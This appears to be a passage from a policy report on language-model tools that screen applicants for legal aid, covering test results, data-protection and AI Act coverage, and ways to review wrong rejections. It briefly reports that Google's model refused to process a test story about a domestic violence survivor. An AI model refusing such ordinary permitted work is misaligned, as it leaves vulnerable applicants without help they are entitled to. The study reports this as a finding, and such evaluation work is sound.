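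*Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes an online tool that four legal aid programmes in Missouri piloted to screen tenants seeking help. Ordinary code checks the tenant's location and income. The tenant then describes her problem in her own words, and a language model compares the description with the programme's intake rules, which staff wrote for their own use. She may get up to ten follow-up questions from the model before the tool shows whether she probably qualifies. The tool also displays the programme's telephone number and a warning that the AI can be wrong.

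Other tools identify the legal problem and leave eligibility to someone else. The Oregon State Bar, the state's professional body for lawyers, uses a classifier called FETCH in its online referral service. An applicant describes what happened, and FETCH shows the two closest of 244 legal categories. If it screens her out, she can call staff.

About 18,000 people a year call the Virginia Legal Aid Society's line, where they may wait two hours. The society is developing an AI agent that interviews callers by voice. *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way*, the software company Paladin's account of a 2026 conference panel, reports that the agent recommends where to send each caller. A paralegal then accepts or revises the agent's summary, according to Citizen Portal's *Virginia Legal Aid Society pilots voice-based AI intake after $900,000 gift* (2026), a machine-written summary.

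AI's role at Mid-Missouri Legal Services, one of the four Missouri programmes, is less clear. Paladin reports that its new system classifies the problem and "checks eligibility", and that applicants can correct it. Another machine-written account, Citizen Portal's *Mid Missouri Legal Services uses AI to classify online intake* (2026), reports that applicants are told AI will not affect eligibility decisions. Perhaps ordinary code checks eligibility. Under most of the definitions in the earlier sections, whether any rule applies would depend on whether AI or ordinary code does this check.

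Legal Aid of North Carolina launched an online portal, JusticeHub, in January 2026. Its director says in Attorney at Law Magazine's *Legal Aid Launches JusticeHub* that applicants can "instantly see if they qualify". The article does not mention a language model. One employee reviews 75 to 100 applications a day, while an intake worker on the telephone handles 20 to 35. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer has five or six minutes per application, which may be enough to spot an obvious mistake in a form but would rarely allow time to call the applicant.

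Lemma, a Boston company, builds intake systems for the Virginia, Oregon and Mid-Missouri organisations, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools*. A flaw in shared components could affect applicants in several states, and no single office would see all the resulting errors.

### Testing language models on intake rules

Steenhuis and Westermann wrote 16 short tenants' stories with ChatGPT's help and edited them to include common and borderline cases. They decided how each of three Missouri programmes should respond to each story, which gave 48 test cases. The right first response was to accept the tenant in 18 cases, deny help in 25 and ask a question in five. They then tested eight language models on all 48.

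GPT-4-turbo did best, with an average F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (how many of a model's denials, say, were right) with recall (how many of the people it should have denied it did deny):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4-turbo should have denied help in 25 cases. Its precision on denials was 0.95, its recall 0.76 and its F1 score 0.84, which implies that it denied help in 20 cases, 19 of them correctly. The other models' average scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.69. Steenhuis and Westermann had refined their instructions on GPT-4-turbo, which probably explains much of its lead.

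The kinds of error matter more here than the averages. Together, the eight models asked 83 unnecessary questions and made 49 wrong acceptances but only three wrong denials. Steenhuis and Westermann conclude that even the weakest models could be safe for screening, because they tend to ask a question or accept the applicant in unclear cases.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly denied no one, but in large part because it rarely denied anyone. It denied help in only seven of the 25 cases where it should have. An office that used it would have sent most of the ineligible applicants on to its staff or asked them more questions, and each extra question makes a worried tenant more likely to give up.

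GPT-4-turbo's answer differed from the expected one nine times. Two of those differences were the researchers' mistakes, because the Kansas City programme accepts tenants who are merely at risk of eviction. Another came from an ambiguous rule. The model's mistakes included missing a $300 minimum for deposit disputes and failing to connect a support animal with disability discrimination. Google's model refused to process one story, about a survivor of domestic violence who was losing her lease because somebody had called the police on her boyfriend.

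The researchers also had a supervising lawyer read 11 simulated conversations with the tool. He marked the overall result correct in 73% of them and found that the tool had missed useful questions in 63%, although he gave it full marks for satisfaction. He was partly looking for facts a lawyer needs to take a case, which is more than the tool had to find out.

All eight models are far behind the current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what today's models could do. The test's other limits would apply to any model. The stories were tidier than most people's, and 48 cases are too few to measure a rare error. Only 18 tenants should have been accepted, so a single wrong denial is an error rate of about 6%.

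### What newer tests add

The San Bernardino report describes a prototype that Stanford students built to interview tenants and write a summary for staff. They tested it on 16 invented scenarios. Its eligibility assessments matched the experts' in about 90% of them, and it never turned away an eligible tenant, because the students had designed it to refer doubtful cases to a person. In one scenario, the tenant faced eviction and had mould in the flat, but the summary left out the mould. The lawyers who reviewed it could notice the omission because they already knew the scenario, and they thought a human intake worker would probably have flagged the mould.

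In *That's So FETCH*, Steenhuis (2025) tested the Oregon classifier on 419 real requests. Its two suggestions included the right category in 97.37% of cases, counting half marks for the right general area of law. Steenhuis judged that two of the 11 errors were clear mistakes by the language models and four were probably mistakes by the staff who had labelled the requests. In one error, a driver who owed $10,000 after a crash wanted help with a payment plan, and the classifier suggested personal injury and property damage instead of debt.

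A high score for classification does not show that a tool can safely reject people. Only 19 of the requests came from people who staff thought had no legal problem, and Steenhuis accepts that this is too few to test how the tool handles such requests. One of these people wrote that arthritis made it hard to walk. FETCH responded with sensible questions about benefits, work and access to buildings, so the person may have had a legal problem after all.

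The facts a reviewer sees depend on what the tool asked. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, tested this with 200 scenarios in which one hidden fact changes the right category. In one, a person asks about separating from a partner, and the hidden fact is that the partner has cut off access to the person's bank account, which makes it a domestic violence case. A separate model revealed the hidden fact only if FETCH asked a relevant question, and FETCH then classified the problem again.

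With GPT-5 added, FETCH's questions brought out relevant facts and improved its classifications. Better instructions alone had not been enough for the cheaper models. The quality of the questions still varied across areas of law. On domestic violence, they fell short of the usual screening in family cases, so Steenhuis and Harvey suggest separate screening questions there. They also found that language models and human experts rated the questions differently, which is a reason not to use one model to certify another's interviews.

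Steenhuis and Harvey also asked seven Oregon State Bar employees for their views. One test query came from someone who wanted their mother's ex-husband out of her house. The staff doubted that the person had any legal right to remove him, but Steenhuis and Harvey noted that rejecting such an applicant automatically might be unethical. They also worried that a filter for violent language would screen out people reporting abuse.

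In all of these studies, people who had built the tool also tested it. None followed real applicants to see who got help.

### When a refusal counts as a decision

If software refused an application to the Legal Aid Agency in England, it would be relatively easy to bring the refusal under the rules on solely automated decisions. The agency applies a statute, so its refusal resembles the denial of a social benefit, which European guidance treats as a legal effect. European human rights law supports this view. In *Airey v Ireland* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights found that Ireland had violated the rights of a woman who could not afford a lawyer to seek a separation from her husband. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires legal aid where people need it for effective access to justice.

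An advice charity has no legal duty to help anyone, so its refusal probably has no legal effect. When the Legal Services Corporation in the United States issued its rule on priorities, commenters worried that applicants might read it as an entitlement to help (Federal Register, 1997). But Article 22 of the GDPR and its British replacement also cover effects that are "similarly significant" to legal ones. A tenant who faces a hearing next week without a lawyer may lose her home, which seems at least as serious as a refused credit application. The case for a significant effect would be weaker for someone who wanted advice about a noisy neighbour, and weaker still if another charity could help in time.

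It is harder to judge whether a place in a queue is significant. Suppose a tool ranks a tenant 90th and the office can call 12 people a day. The office will reach her on the eighth working day, and her hearing is on the sixth. Nobody has refused her, but she gets no help before the hearing. If her hearing were a month away, the same rank would do her little harm. The significance of a ranking therefore depends on the applicant's deadline, and an office that does not ask for the deadline cannot know which of its rankings amount to refusals.

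The UK ICO's draft guidance would probably treat the ranking as a decision, since the tool analyses the applicants to produce it. If staff almost always worked down the list, a court could also treat the ranking as a decision, as the Court of Justice did with SCHUFA's credit scores. In the Missouri tool, the language model that interprets a tenant's story would make a decision under the draft, but the code that checks income and location would not, because it only applies fixed rules.

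In Europe, an applicant who mentions her arthritis or a support animal in her story has disclosed health data, so the stricter conditions for sensitive data would apply if a tool used that story to reject her without human involvement. Neither the GDPR nor the UK's version exempts charities. It would be much simpler to have a person make any refusal based on the story.

### Rules that miss the legal aid office

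California's rules do not cover the San Bernardino office because it is a nonprofit. The rules would not apply even if a for-profit company ran the same intake for the office, because they exclude legal services.

Colorado's Act covers nonprofits but also leaves out legal services, so to be covered, an applicant there would have to argue that free legal help is a public benefit. That argument is stronger for an office that spends government money than for one that relies on donations, but LSC's offices are independent organisations whose staff decide which cases to take.

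If she won that argument, the exclusions for routing and triage would probably not cover a tool that rejects or ranks applicants, because it influences who gets help. FETCH would have a better claim to them when it only sends an accepted applicant to the right lawyer. So would the D.C. Bar's telephone assistant, which suggests organisations and offers to connect the caller (Conrad, 2026, *Meet L.E.S.L.Y., the Pro Bono Center's Innovative AI Concierge*). The Stanford prototype's summary might qualify for the exclusion for summarising tools unless it includes a flag such as "urgent", which is a conclusion about the applicant.

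The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities, or others on their behalf, use it to evaluate eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services". The Legal Aid Agency's equivalent in an EU country is a public authority, and an advice centre that applies the state's means test might be acting on that authority's behalf. But the Act's preamble gives health care, social security, social services and housing assistance as examples and does not mention legal aid, so a regulator could decide either way on whether legal aid counts. The category probably does not cover a charity that spends its own money and sets its own priorities.

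The Act lists triage systems for emergency patients as high-risk, but it has no such entry for people with urgent legal problems. It also exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural task. The preamble's examples include sorting incoming documents into categories, which is close to what FETCH does. The exemption does not cover profiling, so a tool that predicted how likely an applicant was to win or to keep in touch would not be exempt, but one that only labelled a problem "housing" might be.

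### The complaint procedure legal aid already has

The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) has required its offices to have a complaint procedure since 1977 (Legal Services Corporation, 2007). Under the current rule, *Client Grievance Procedures* (eCFR, 2007), an office must have a simple procedure for anyone it refuses, tell applicants about it, and let them confer with the executive director or someone the director chooses. Where practical, they can also talk to a member of the governing body.

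The refusal itself is the trigger, whether a person, a points table or a language model made it. None of the new definitions is as broad.

| | LSC complaint procedure | UK safeguards, Article 22C | Colorado's Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies if no tool was involved | Yes | No | No |
| Applies if a person meaningfully reviewed the case first | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool materially influenced the outcome |
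| What the applicant gets | A conversation with the director or a delegate | Human intervention and a way to contest the result | Review and reconsideration |
| What the reviewer must consider | Not specified | Her representations | Relevant, available primary evidence |
| Deadline | None | One month, sometimes three | Left to the department's rules |

The procedure sets much looser requirements for the review. It does not require reasons, a fresh decision or a reviewer who had no part in the refusal, though a director can change the outcome. Existing clients who complain about the quality of their lawyer's work have stronger rights. They can put their case to a committee of lawyers and client representatives, and the office must keep a file of every complaint and its result for LSC to inspect. The rule does not require a file of complaints from people the office refused. Offices turn away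 1.8 million eligible people each year, so a committee hearing for each would be unworkable, but recording complaints would take little work and would show which kinds of refusal are repeatedly wrong.

When the Legal Aid Agency in England and Wales refuses to fund someone's representation, that person can ask it to review the decision and then, in many cases, appeal to an independent adjudicator, a lawyer from outside the agency. This process is closer to Colorado's idea of a review, and the adjudicator is more independent than a director who reviews her own office's work. It doesn't help people whom every local solicitor has turned away for lack of time.

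Under the American procedure, an applicant can complain about a decision to deny her help, but an online message that she "probably" does not qualify may not count as a decision. If she believes the message and closes the page, the office could say that it never refused her and so never had to mention the complaint procedure. LSC's figures would also omit her, because they count only people who complete intake. An office can solve most of this problem by showing the complaint notice on the same screen as the message, with a button that asks a member of staff to look at her answers. Giving her a telephone number would help less if callers have to wait two hours.

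### Sixty people the tool gets wrong

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an office through a tool and 600 of them are eligible. The tool wrongly rejects 60 eligible applicants and wrongly accepts 40 ineligible ones. These figures are invented, and the rate of wrong rejections is higher than in the Missouri test.

| | Tool accepts | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 540 | 60 | 600 |
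| Not eligible | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

The tool decided 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, but it rejected one in ten eligible applicants, and one in seven of the applicants it rejected was eligible.

Staff interview everyone the tool accepts, so they will discover the 40 wrong acceptances without any special effort. Even careful interviews won't reveal any of the 60 wrong rejections, because staff don't interview the applicants the tool rejects.

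The table shows what different reviews would find if each file took ten minutes and the reviewer spotted every mistake. The fourth row also assumes that 300 of the rejections are based on income or address and 120 on the model's interpretation of the applicant's story, and that 50 of the 60 mistakes are among those 120.

| Review | Files | Hours | Eligible people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every acceptance | 580 | 97 | 0 |
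| Complaints, if 5% of rejected people complain | 21 | 3.5 | 3 |
| A random tenth of the rejections | 42 | 7 | About 6 |
| Rejections that rest on the story | 120 | 20 | 50 |
| Every rejection | 420 | 70 | 60 |

Complaints add little work for the office because almost nobody makes one, and people who trust the tool's answer have no reason to. The random sample finds few people, but unlike complaints, it lets the office estimate how many it is missing.

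Checking the story-based rejections is the best use of time in this example. It also fits the British draft guidance fairly well, because the unchecked rejections come from fixed rules. It would miss ten people who were wrongly rejected, such as someone who typed her yearly income into the monthly box, or who earned slightly too much but qualified for an exception. The office could catch some of them by having the tool repeat the figures to the applicant before it rejects her.

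All of these reviews require the office to keep applicants' answers and contact information. The Missouri tool asks tenants to leave identifying details out of their stories, which protects their privacy but would make it harder to call back someone the tool had wrongly rejected.

### The time that review takes from clients

An office manager could object that the review takes 70 hours, nearly two weeks of one employee's work. If brief advice takes an hour, the same time could help 70 people. The review would find 60 more eligible applicants, but the office is already full. If it can take 300 clients and already has 540 eligible applicants, adding 60 changes who gets help but not how many people do. Funding is also likely to get tighter. LSC has $540 million for 2026, and the White House has proposed ending its grants.

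Checking every rejection is often a poor use of a legal aid office's scarce staff. The office has a stronger objection to such checks than a lender would, because its savings go to other people in need, while a lender keeps its own.

Staff time is a weaker argument for checking no rejections at all, because the tool saves time compared with the process it replaced. If staff had interviewed all 1,000 applicants for 25 minutes each, it would have taken about 417 hours. Interviewing only the 580 whom the tool accepts takes about 242, which saves 175 hours. Checking every rejection would take 70 of those hours, leaving a saving of 105. Checking only the 120 story-based rejections would take 20, leaving 155. Intake workers also cannot always give legal advice, so saving an hour of their time does not necessarily give clients another hour of help.

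The 60 are probably not a random selection. The Missouri and Oregon tests suggest that a tool does worst when the applicant does not mention the fact that matters, or does not know that it matters. This probably happens more often with frightened people and those with little schooling than with articulate people. If the office has room for only half of its eligible applicants, it should choose by need, and it cannot do that if the tool has already removed some of the neediest.

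A sensible compromise is to focus human review on the rejections that would do the most damage if wrong. A person would check every rejection involving violence, a child, the possible loss of a home or a deadline within two weeks, and a random tenth of the rest. If reviewers found in the sample that the tool kept wrongly rejecting tenants with support animals, staff could correct its instructions in an afternoon, which would help every later applicant with the same problem without anyone reading their files.
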